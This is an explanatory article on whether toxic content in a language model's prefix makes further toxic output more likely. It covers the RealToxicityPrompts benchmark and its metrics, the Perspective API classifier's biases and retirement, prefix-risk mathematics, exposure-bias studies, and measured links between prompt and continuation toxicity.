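# Toxicity accumulation in autoregressive text generation and the role of the input prefix in detoxification

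## How language models write text and how toxicity is scored

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text before the next prediction. This is called autoregressive generation. For example, a model given the harmless opening "The final whistle blew, and the coach" might continue with "shook the referee's hand and thanked him for a fair match" or with "called the referee a clueless clown and told him to buy some glasses". The second continuation becomes hostile somewhere around "called", and after "called the referee a clueless", hardly any polite word would still fit.

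Researchers who study toxic output want to know whether that small example is typical. The opening a person supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. The prefix is all the text present at a given step, so it starts as the prompt and grows with each new token. Toxicity accumulation is the claim that toxic content in the prefix makes further toxic content more likely. If the claim holds, detoxification methods, which aim to make output less toxic, should work better when they account for the risk already in the prefix. Whether toxicity accumulates this way, how strongly the prefix affects what follows, and whether such methods work are empirical questions, and the answers depend a good deal on how researchers sample text from a model and score it.

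### From probabilities to text

The probability of a whole text splits into a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". This factorisation is an identity that holds for any distribution over sequences, and the model estimates each factor. In the coach example, suppose each word is one token and the model gives "called" a probability of 0.04, then "the" 0.5, "referee" 0.3, "a" 0.5 and "clueless" 0.01. The probability of the five words together is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.00003, so this continuation was very unlikely in advance. Once it has been sampled, though, its low probability doesn't affect later predictions, because every later factor takes those five words as given. An insult also enters the next prediction in the same way whether it came from the prompt or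 from the model's own earlier output.

A sampling procedure uses these probabilities to choose each token, usually after adjusting them. One adjustment, called temperature (T), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A T of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, while a lower T shifts probability toward the likely tokens and a higher T toward the unlikely ones. For example, if the five candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, and the last is an insult, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the insult's probability from 3% to about 0.25%.

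Nucleus sampling instead keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p = 0.9, it keeps the first three candidates, which sum to 0.92, so the insult cannot be chosen at this step. After a hostile prefix, the same insult might have a probability of 0.30 and would easily be kept. A model's toxicity figure therefore depends on its sampling settings, which can matter more after some prefixes than after others.

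How a model continues a text also depends on its training. A base model is trained only to continue text, mostly from the web and books. Given the first half of an angry forum comment, it tends to write a similarly angry second half. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of good answers and often on human preferences between answers. Given the same half-comment, the instruction-tuned model may refuse or reply mildly. Both kinds of model write left to right using the same factorisation, but the further training changes the probabilities assigned to each next token. Much of the research on toxic continuations uses base models from 2018 to 2020, which differ greatly from the chat assistants most people now use.

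### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

The standard test comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a set of about 100,000 sentence openings taken from the OpenWebText Corpus, which holds roughly eight million English web documents that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues split the documents into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that returns a number from 0 to 1. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1) and cut each sentence in half by word count. They used the first half as the prompt and the second as the human-written continuation, and scored each half separately.

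Sampling equally from each band makes toxic text far more common in the set than on the web. About 2.1% of the documents in the corpus scored 0.5 or more, so a random sample would have contained few toxic openings.

The prompts labelled non-toxic are not a random sample of harmless openings, because the bands apply to whole sentences and the label applies only to the first half. After filtering, the set held 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. About half of the full sentences had scored 0.5 or more, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, over a third, came from sentences that were toxic as a whole. Consistent with this, Gehman and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between the scores of the two halves (r = −0.08), since toxicity usually appears in only one of them. The classifier scores these prompts as harmless, but a model that has learned how such sentences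 tend to end will sometimes give them toxic endings. Results on this group therefore probably overstate how much toxicity the same model would produce from ordinary harmless text.

To test a model, Gehman and colleagues fed it each prompt and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, at temperature 1 and with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. The classifier then scored each continuation without its prompt. They reported two summary figures, which most later work has adopted:

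- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of one prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

In a test with two prompts and 25 continuations per prompt, suppose that 24 continuations of prompt A score below 0.2 and one scores 0.62, while the highest score for prompt B is 0.30. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.62 and 0.30, which is 0.46. The toxicity probability is 0.5 because one of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation. However, only one of the 50 continuations (2%) was toxic. Both metrics describe the worst of many attempts, so a toxicity probability of 0.5 does not mean that half of the output is toxic.

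If every continuation of every prompt in a group has the same chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on the toxic ones. Solving for q gives a per-sample rate of about 2.6% for the non-toxic group and about 8.1% for the toxic group. Under this assumption, the per-sample rate is about three times as high in the toxic group, but the toxicity probability is less than twice as high because the metric compresses differences as it approaches its maximum of 1.

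Because prompts differ in how often they produce toxic text, 2.6% and 8.1% are lower bounds on the average rate. A prompt counts once, whether it yields one toxic continuation or 25. If half of the prompts had a rate of 0.5% per sample and the other half 7.1%, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but the average rate would be 3.8%. In the extreme case, where 48% of prompts always gave toxic text and the rest never did, the average rate would be 48%. Telling these cases apart requires the individual scores.

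Toxicity probability also depends on the number of samples. At a uniform rate of 2.6%, it would be about 0.12 with 5 samples, 0.23 with 10 and 0.93 with 100, all from the same model. Gehman and colleagues drew 10 samples instead of 25 for one detoxification method that ran too slowly, which alone lowers that method's scores. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, uses 5 continuations per prompt, so its figures cannot be compared with theirs.

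### What the Perspective API measures

Nearly all of these numbers come from one classifier, the Perspective API. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free service to help publishers and platforms sort reader comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service returns a main toxicity score, along with scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and some other attributes. Researchers studying language models mostly use the toxicity score and count text that scores 0.5 or higher as toxic.

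Researchers disagree about how literally to take that number. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model by adjusting its outputs to match observed frequencies. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the score uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised it against a set in which half of the comments were toxic, unlike any real body of text. The two positions are closer than they sound. A score of 0.9 may well mean a 90% chance of toxicity when half of the comments are toxic. If only one comment in fifty were toxic and the classifier otherwise behaved the same, that score would mean a probability of only about 16%. This hardly matters for comparing two models on the same prompts, but it does matter to anyone who reads "0.5 or more" as "probably toxic".

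Three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers labelled 100 web documents for toxicity by hand and agreed with the classifier in 88% of cases. On 100 texts generated by GPT-2, the agreement was 80%, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Both samples are small, but the classifier seems to do worse on generated text, which is what the benchmark uses it to score.

The classifier also has known biases. An early version rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic because it names an identity. Text in African American English tends to get higher scores. In the RealToxicityPrompts data, the toxicity score correlated with the likelihood that a text was in that dialect, at 0.16 for prompts and 0.21 for the human continuations. The classifier relies heavily on swearwords and slurs, so it gives friendly swearing high scores and can miss hatred expressed in polite words. Its scores can also be unreliable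 outside English. Hartmann and colleagues report that one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. On the site of their Conversation AI project, the developers advise against using the API for automated moderation because the models make too many errors.

The reliance on swearwords is the most problematic of these faults for measuring accumulation. If a model continues the casual swearing in its prompt, toxicity will appear to be self-reinforcing even when no one is insulting anyone. A detoxification method that only suppresses swearwords will look better than it is. The classifier also scores each text in isolation, without information about who is speaking to whom, and processes only the first 501 characters. A 20-token continuation fits easily within that limit, but a study of whole pages has to score them in pieces.

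The evaluation of several detoxification methods is also circular, because they learn from examples labelled by the Perspective API and are then evaluated by the same API. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a system that has learned the classifier's mistakes will score well on a test that contains the same mistakes.

### A moving measure, soon to disappear

Jigsaw periodically retrained the classifier, often without telling its users, who could not call earlier versions. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts texts with the API in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text says 49%). The top band, designed to hold 25,000 sentences, now held 5,228. Some of the change came from corrected errors.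 The opening "Are you developing an IoT product", where IoT refers to internet-connected devices, scored 0.78 in 2020 and 0.02 in 2023. The original set of toxic prompts therefore included some that no reader would call toxic, and every study that used the published labels inherited them.

The HELM benchmark had kept the toxicity scores that each of its 37 models received when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the share of text classed as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 places in the ranking went to a different model. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months before, fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Such shifts favour newer methods, because a paper that copies an older method's published score and runs its own output through a more lenient classifier will report an improvement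 even if the two methods are equally good. Rescoring only the continuations does not fully solve the problem, because the prompts are still divided into toxic and non-toxic using the old labels. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to release their generated texts, date every score, and rescore earlier work before comparing with it.

That last piece of advice will soon be impossible to follow, because the service will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Researchers have made considerable use of it, however. Hartmann and colleagues count 241 papers that use or study the API, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

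Hartmann and colleagues recommend that, before the deadline, researchers archive Perspective scores for every dataset and benchmark, along with the query date, the threshold and, where known, the version. They have begun such an archive by scoring 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, between May and August 2026. The archive provides a baseline for existing texts, but it cannot include scores for continuations that new models or methods will generate later, so they recommend using it only for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or else calibrated classifiers with public weights and clear version numbers. They also recommend that researchers who use a language model to judge toxicity publish its settings and instructions.

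Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a lasting successor, five technical and five about governance. Several address faults described above by requiring that each result name a fixed version of the tool, that the score reflect how far human annotators agree, that the classifier take the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation into account, and that no tool both label the training data and grade the resulting model. Their position paper reviews candidate replacements but does not test any. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and carries over Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service can change while the name stays the same. Open guard models such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from a written policy, which each user can word differently. Hartmann and colleagues judge that none of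 these tools offers both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures.

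## When left-to-right generation should make toxicity accumulate

A toxicity classifier scores a finished continuation, but accumulation is a claim about what happens while the model is still writing. Reasoning about it takes a number that describes an unfinished text. Prefix risk is such a number. It is the probability that the finished text will be toxic, given the prompt x and the first t tokens of the continuation:

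Rₜ = P(finished text is toxic | x, y₁, …, yₜ)

The probability covers every way the model might complete the text under its sampling settings, up to a fixed limit such as 20 tokens. The "finished text" excludes the prompt, as in the RealToxicityPrompts test, because an insult in the prompt would otherwise put the risk at 1 before the model generated anything. R₀ is the risk after the prompt alone. After the last token, the risk is either 0 or 1 because the text is complete.

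### Why the risk stays level on average

Every toxic ending has to pass through some next token. If p(z) is the probability that the model picks token z next, and Rₜ₊₁(z) is the risk once z is in place, the law of total probability gives

Rₜ = Σ p(z) × Rₜ₊₁(z), summed over all tokens z in the vocabulary.

The right-hand side is the average risk after the next token, weighted by the probability that the model picks each token. So when a model samples its own tokens, the expected risk after the next token equals the current risk.

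The football coach example can be worked through with invented numbers. After "The final whistle blew, and the coach", the model writes "shook" with probability 0.60, leaving a risk of 1%; "called" with probability 0.04, leaving a risk of 45%; and some other word with probability 0.36, leaving a risk of 2%. The risk before the choice is therefore 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.45 + 0.36 × 0.02, or 3.1%. The model writes "called" only one time in 25, but doing so multiplies the risk by more than fourteen, while any other choice lowers it slightly.

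Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, state the same identity for a general reward rather than toxicity. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the probability Vₜ that the finished response will be safe. If "unsafe" means toxic, then Rₜ = 1 − Vₜ. They point out that Vₜ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value.

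Applying the identity at every step, from the prompt to the last token, shows that the share of continuations that end up toxic is exactly R₀, which depends on the prompt. The per-sample rates for GPT-2 in the previous section are lower bounds on the average R₀ for non-toxic prompts and for toxic prompts.

The risk of a single text behaves quite differently from the average risk, because it has to finish at 0 or 1. For most texts it falls towards 0, and for a few it jumps. Ville's inequality, a standard result about martingales that cannot go below zero, limits the chance that the risk ever reaches a level a to at most R₀/a. From a starting risk of 3%, at most 6% of texts ever reach a risk of 50%. Einbinder and colleagues use the inequality to bound false alarms. For the same starting risk, their formula implies that at most 3.1% of the texts that end harmlessly pass through a prefix with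 a risk above 50%.

Anyone who collects toxic outputs and reads them from the beginning will see what looks like escalation, whether or not one insult makes the next more likely. Among texts that end toxic, the risk has to rise because it finishes at 1. In the coach example, the average risk after the first word is 27% among continuations that will turn out toxic and 2.4% among those that will not, though the overall average is still 3.1%.

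The constant average is still compatible with accumulation, because R₀ already includes everything that could happen later, including feedback among toxic tokens. The identity holds whether a first insult makes the rest of the text much more toxic or has no effect on it. It rules out only an upward drift in the probability of a toxic *ending*, and doesn't limit how toxic the ending is or how the toxic words cluster.

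The identity also holds only when the risk is computed for the same process that generates the text. If someone computes the risk for plain sampling but generates with nucleus sampling, the token probabilities no longer match those in the formula, and the average risk can drift up or down. Steering methods aim for a downward drift. Mudgal and colleagues define a decoding method's advantage as the expected change in value at the next token, which is zero for the unmodified model, and look for methods that make it positive. A learned estimate of the risk can also drift because it contains errors. The end point has to stay fixed too, because the risk that a 128-token text turns toxic is a different quantity from the risk for its first 20 tokens, and usually a larger one.

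### Exposure, contagion and differences between prompts

People use "accumulation" to mean at least three things, and simple models with made-up rates show how much they differ. Each model uses the hazard, the probability that the next token is toxic given the prefix. For simplicity, a text counts as toxic if it contains at least one toxic token. Real insults often span several tokens and real classifiers score whole passages, so the figures illustrate mechanisms and don't estimate any language model's behaviour.

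**Exposure** alone makes longer texts more likely to be toxic, because they contain more tokens that could be toxic. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% at every step, whatever came before. The chance of at least one toxic token in n tokens is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 20 tokens and 47% for 128. For a 20-token text, the prefix risk starts at 9.5%. It falls to 9.1% if the first token is harmless and jumps to 100% if that token is toxic, which happens one time in 200, so the average risk after one token is still 9.5%.

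**Contagion.** Now suppose the hazard is 0.5% until the first toxic token and 10% from then on. The share of 20-token texts with a toxic token is still 9.5%, because the hazard rises only after a text already has one. But the expected number of toxic tokens per text rises from 20 × 0.005 = 0.10 under exposure to about 0.19. First toxic tokens contribute 0.095 of this. Averaged over all texts, including those with no toxic tokens, 0.92 tokens come after a first toxic token, and a tenth of these are toxic, which adds 0.092. The gap widens with length. In 128 tokens, exposure alone gives 0.64 toxic tokens per text and contagion gives 3.8, while the share of texts with any toxic token is 47% in both cases.

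**Differences between prompts.** Finally, suppose that 10% of prompts give a constant hazard of 5% and the other 90% give none. The average hazard is again 0.5%. But toxic tokens appear only in texts that started from one of the bad prompts, where the next token has a 5% chance of being toxic. When all the texts are pooled, a token that follows a toxic one is therefore ten times as likely to be toxic as the average token. The first toxic token has no effect on the second and only indicates which kind of prompt the text came from, but a researcher looking at the pooled texts might well report that one toxic token makes another more likely.

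| Measurement | Exposure | Contagion | Prompt differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token texts with a toxic token | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| 128-token texts with a toxic token | 47% | 47% | 10% |
| Expected toxic tokens in 20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity probability, 25 samples of 20 tokens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the 128th token is toxic | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Hazard just after a toxic token, prompts pooled | 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
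| Hazard after a toxic token ÷ hazard after a clean prefix, same prompt | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Toxicity probability, the standard metric, can misrepresent how many toxic tokens a model generates. Exposure and prompt differences produce the same number of toxic tokens overall, but toxicity probability is 0.92 for exposure and only 0.10 for prompt differences, because all the toxicity there comes from the bad prompts. Contagion does not change the metric. If one insult is enough to push a text's score past 0.5, a model could go from one insult per toxic text to two or three and have the same toxicity probability.

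### Measurements that tell them apart

Differences between prompts are the easiest to detect, because a researcher can sample the same prompt many times. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt, which is enough for a rough test. If every prompt carried the same 9.5% risk, almost all would give between zero and six toxic continuations out of 25, averaging 2.4. In the prompt-difference model, nine prompts in ten would give none and one in ten would give about 16.

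The timing of the *first* toxic token offers a second check. Under exposure or contagion, the hazard after a clean prefix stays at 0.5% regardless of the prefix's length. With prompt differences, it falls as the clean prefix grows, because texts from bad prompts keep dropping out of the clean group. After 20 clean tokens, only 3.8% of the remaining texts come from bad prompts, and the hazard is down to 0.19%.

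Detecting contagion requires looking at what happens after the first toxic token. Under contagion, the share of tokens that are toxic rises from 0.5% at the first position to 1.4% at the 20th and 5.0% at the 128th. A rising share suggests contagion but doesn't prove it, because the hazard can also depend on position for ordinary reasons, such as where sentences start or how far the text has moved from a harmless prompt. The section on length covers how the share changes in real models. A more direct test is to compare the hazard after toxic and clean prefixes of equal length for the same prompt.

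Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of the toxic token, because the two texts share a prompt but their prefixes also differ in other ways by the time the token appears. In the coach example, "called the referee a" made an insult likely before "clueless" appeared. If a second insult follows, the earlier hostile wording may have caused both.

A researcher can get around this by intervening on the text. They can take the text up to and including "a clueless clown", replace only those words with "a cautious man", and sample many continuations of each version. The text so far is the model's only information about where the story is going, so a reliable difference between the two sets of continuations must come from the changed words. This is an unusually clean experiment, and nobody can run it on a human author, who cannot erase an insult and start again from the same state of mind.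 It still leaves some doubt about which change caused the difference, because the swap alters meaning as well as tone. Real models presumably show all three patterns at once, and only measurement can determine the proportions.

### Do mistakes compound in general?

The idea that toxicity feeds on itself resembles an older, broader concern about language models. During training, a model predicts each next word from a prefix that a person wrote. During generation, the prefix consists increasingly of the model's own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias (unrelated to the exposure model above). They worry that a small mistake makes the prefix less like the training text, which leads the model to make more mistakes and move even further from that text.

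*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) bounds the accumulation of errors using ideas from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per step on human-written prefixes, measured against an ideal model of the text. Over T steps of the model's own generation, the total error lies between Tε and T²ε. The lower bound applies when mistakes don't affect later steps, and the upper bound applies when each mistake spoils everything after it. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the range is 1 to 100, so theory alone doesn't settle how much error accumulates.

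He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the worry directly in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. If a model's own prefixes are the problem, human-written prefixes should make its next words noticeably better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 100 more tokens from either the article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, and the researchers compared their quality between the two kinds of prefix.

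The difference was tiny. On BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with human reference texts, scores after human prefixes were 0.998 to 1.003 times the scores after the model's own. The only sign that the gap grew with prefix length was in a measure of diversity, where the ratio rose from 1.002 with 20-token prefixes to 1.010 with 100-token ones. Crowdworkers rated 250 passages in each condition on a scale from 0 to 5, and the gap in quality was 0.02 to 0.04 points. The gap in consistency with the preceding text was 0.11 to 0.13 points, or about 3%, and did not widen between 20 and 60 tokens. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because it is harder for a passage to be consistent with a prefix that makes less sense.

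Scores for 20-token passages could hide damage to individual predictions, so He and colleagues also measured next-word probabilities. Because the true probabilities for human text are unknown, they used one trained model in place of human writers, trained a smaller model on its output, and measured how far the smaller model's predictions deviated from the first model's. On the more sensitive of two distance measures, the deviation was 1% to 3% larger after the smaller model's own prefixes than after the first model's, with no upward trend from 20 to 100 tokens.

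He and colleagues then damaged the prefixes. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random lowered quality by about 10%. Shuffling the words lowered it by 6% with a 20-token prefix and 11% with a 100-token one, and nearly doubled the deviation in the next word. But when the model wrote more text before the scoring began, the quality loss shrank, and it shrank more the longer that text was. For example, after a scrambled biography of an Australian air marshal, the model wrote fairly sensible sentences about wing commanders. They named this self-recovery and suggested that it offsets exposure bias.

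An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), gives a theoretical reason to doubt that errors compound. Training on human prefixes, one word at a time, is mathematically the same as bringing the model's distribution over whole texts, which it samples from, as close as possible to the human one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper also builds a two-word toy model in which errors do compound. The data begin with A and B equally often, but the model picks A first 90% of the time and predicts badly after it, so its error on its own prefixes is 1.8 times its error on the data's. Training is unlikely to produce such a model, because one that predicts well after B and badly after A has presumably seen more texts that begin with B, and should then favour B. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Actual models fall short of the closest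 possible fit, and the dispute is about how far they fall short on their own prefixes.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They sampled completions of up to 512 tokens from the smallest GPT-2, using 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, and took a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as the ideal model. They found that total error grew faster than length, and describe the growth as near-quadratic. Error exceeded the no-compounding baseline by 61% when the model always chose the most likely word, 49% with nucleus sampling, 39% with plain sampling and 25% at a temperature of 1.2. Perplexity on human text, the usual measure of how well a model predicts, correlated almost perfectly with error per step (0.9997) but only loosely with accumulated error per token (0.40), so a test on human prefixes alone can miss the accumulation.

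The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An excess of 39% is small compared with the theoretical worst case, in which 512 steps would multiply the error by 512. If the excess grows in proportion to length, as Arora and colleagues report, it would be around 8% after 100 tokens, the longest prefix that He and colleagues tried. That is still more than their 1% to 3%, but the two groups measured error differently, and "error" in the GPT-2 experiment means disagreement with another GPT-2. One reasonable reading is that errors compound only slightly over the first hundred tokens of sampled text, but seriously in long texts when the model always picks the most likely word. All of these experiments used small, outdated base models, and none measured toxicity.

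### Why recovering quality need not mean recovering from toxicity

A model that recovers from a scrambled prefix need not recover from a toxic one, because the two kinds of prefix predict different continuations. Human text rarely follows a jumble of words with more jumble, so a model trained on it returns to ordinary sentences. A hostile comment, however, is fluent, and the training data contain plenty of examples of how such comments continue. People who have written one insult often write another, so for a model that imitates people, more hostility is frequently the correct prediction.

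Suppose that human writers who have just insulted someone do it again within 20 words 40% of the time, and that other writers insult someone within 20 words 2% of the time. A model that matches both rates shows strong contagion but makes no error in the sense that Arora and colleagues use. A model that insulted again only 10% of the time would be recovering from toxicity, but it would score worse on the same measure because it predicts human text badly. The theoretical argument for trusting standard training leads to the same conclusion, because a model with exactly the human distribution over whole texts would reproduce any clustering of insults in that distribution.

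The self-recovery experiments could not have detected any of this. Their text came from Wikipedia, which contains few insults, and their quality scores were higher for text that resembled it. The consistency rating might even have favoured a model that stayed rude, since it measured how well the new text fitted the preceding text, and a sudden switch from abuse to politeness would fit poorly.

Text quality and toxicity do worsen together in one case, when the model gets stuck in a loop. When GPT-2 always took the most likely word, about 90% of its four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 19% under plain sampling and 3% in human text. In one example that Arora and colleagues print, the claim that the British and the Americans broke a blockade on 23 December appears four times in a row. An insult would repeat in the same way if the model got stuck on it. The standard toxicity test samples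 at random and stops after 20 tokens, so such loops probably contribute little to its results.

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) notes that language models can reproduce or amplify the toxic language in their training data. A model can reproduce toxicity without compounding errors, just by accurately imitating people who were already hostile. In the example above, amplification would mean a second insult 60% of the time instead of 40%, and compounding errors could explain that increase. Telling reproduction from amplification requires comparing human and model continuations of the same prefixes, scored by the same classifier.

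## How closely continuations follow the toxicity of their prompts

The simplest way to look for accumulation in a real model is to sort prompts by toxicity and check whether more toxic prompts lead to more toxic continuations. Gehman and colleagues did this in 2020 with four base models. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on books. GPT-2 was about the same size and was trained on web pages, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. CTRL takes a control token that names the kind of text to write, and they ran it once with the token for web text and once with the token for Wikipedia. The table gives the results for 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.

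| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

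Toxic prompts led to more toxic text in every row. If every prompt in a group had the same chance of producing a toxic sample, that chance would be roughly two and a half to three times as high for toxic prompts as for non-toxic ones. The choice of model mattered much less. Without a prompt, CTRL in its Wikipedia setting was clearly less toxic than the other models, but it was almost as toxic as they were when continuing the same half-sentences.

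Prompts that the classifier rated non-toxic also raised GPT-2's toxicity probability, from 0.33 with no prompt to 0.48, probably because many of them were the first halves of sentences with toxic endings.

### Larger models match their prompts more closely

GPT-3 had nearly the same scores as GPT-2 despite having over a thousand times as many parameters, but their training data also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Gopher, a family of base models that DeepMind presented in 2021, allows a fairer comparison, with sizes from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. DeepMind sampled 25 continuations for each of about 10,000 prompts from the same dataset. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and the effect was stronger in the larger models, levelling off near 7.1 billion parameters.

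Without a prompt, toxicity stayed low at every model size, slightly below the level in the training data, so the larger models were not more toxic in general. They were better at recognising toxicity. Shown 20 labelled comments and asked to classify new ones, the largest model scored about 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the small ones did about as well as guessing or worse. Recognising toxicity and continuing it plausibly improve together, since a model can hardly match a comment's hostility if it can't detect it.

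DeepMind also put a long introduction before the user's words, which described a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. With this introduction, toxicity no longer rose with model size, and it tended to fall slightly for all but the most toxic prompts. This fits the same explanation, because the introduction is also part of the prefix, and a larger model follows it more closely.

The Pythia models, which share their training data and differ in size, show a similar plateau. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that their average toxicity on English prompts rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters, then barely changed up to 12 billion. Across base models from different families, however, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015. Size seems to matter within a family up to a few billion parameters, which nearly all current models exceed,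 and differences in training data easily hide its effect.

### Why the human halves show the opposite pattern

Google ran a similar test on GLaM, another base model from 2021, generating 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts. The toxicity of the model's continuations rose closely with that of the prompts. Google also plotted the original human endings, which became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. This is consistent with the correlation of −0.08 that Gehman and colleagues had found between the toxicity of prompts and their human endings.

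People and a model continued the same prefixes, but the dataset's sampling produces most of the human pattern, as Google's researchers recognised. The comparison therefore doesn't reliably separate reproduction from amplification, or show that people calm down after an insult while models escalate.

Balancing a dataset between toxic and harmless sentences can make a toxic opening appear to make a toxic ending much less likely, even when the two are unrelated. Suppose each half of 10,000 hypothetical web sentences has a 10% chance of being toxic, independently of the other half. Then 100 sentences are toxic in both halves, 900 only in the first, 900 only in the second, and 8,100 in neither. A balanced dataset would contain all 1,900 sentences with a toxic half and 1,900 of the harmless ones. In that dataset, 100 of the 1,000 toxic first halves (10%) have a toxic ending, compared with 900 of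 the 2,800 harmless first halves (32%).

This happens because a sentence with a harmless opening enters the toxic group only if its ending is toxic, whereas a toxic opening is enough by itself. The balanced dataset therefore contains far too many harmless openings with toxic endings.

The same sampling can hide a real link. Suppose instead that 300 sentences are toxic in both halves, 700 only in the first, 700 only in the second, and 8,300 in neither. A toxic second half is then almost four times as likely after a toxic first half as after a harmless one.

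| Measurement | Independent halves | Linked halves |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences: toxic ending after a toxic opening | 10% | 30% |
| All sentences: toxic ending after a harmless opening | 10% | 7.8% |
| Correlation in all sentences | 0 | 0.22 |
| Balanced dataset: toxic ending after a toxic opening | 10% | 30% |
| Balanced dataset: toxic ending after a harmless opening | 32% | 29% |
| Correlation in the balanced dataset | −0.22 | 0.01 |

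The link is strong in the sentences as people wrote them but disappears in the balanced dataset. The measured −0.08 lies between the two columns, so it is compatible with people following one insult with another. We can't tell from the dataset how strong that tendency is, because the toy example treats toxicity as all or nothing and its 10% is arbitrary. The human endings are not a clean baseline. A random sample of web sentences would be better, as would continuations of the prompts by new writers who haven't seen the originals.

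Google also suggested that models sometimes follow their prompts too closely and repeat phrases from them. Repetition would be a real difference from human writing, but the comparison with these human endings can't measure how large that difference is.

### Instruction tuning weakens the link

Jain and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 62 models and prompts in 17 languages. They made their prompts by cutting whole documents, rather than sentences, in half, so the prompts average about 400 tokens. For each of 5,000 prompts per language, they sampled ten continuations of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Across all models, the correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its continuation was 0.49.

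The correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for models tuned to follow instructions, and 0.49 for models tuned further on preferences between answers. Squaring these values shows that a straight-line relationship with prompt toxicity accounts for about 42%, 19% and 24% of the variation in continuation toxicity. The correlation also varied widely between model families, with TinyLlama, MPT and Pythia all above 0.7 and Yi, Qwen and Tulu 2 between 0.26 and 0.32.

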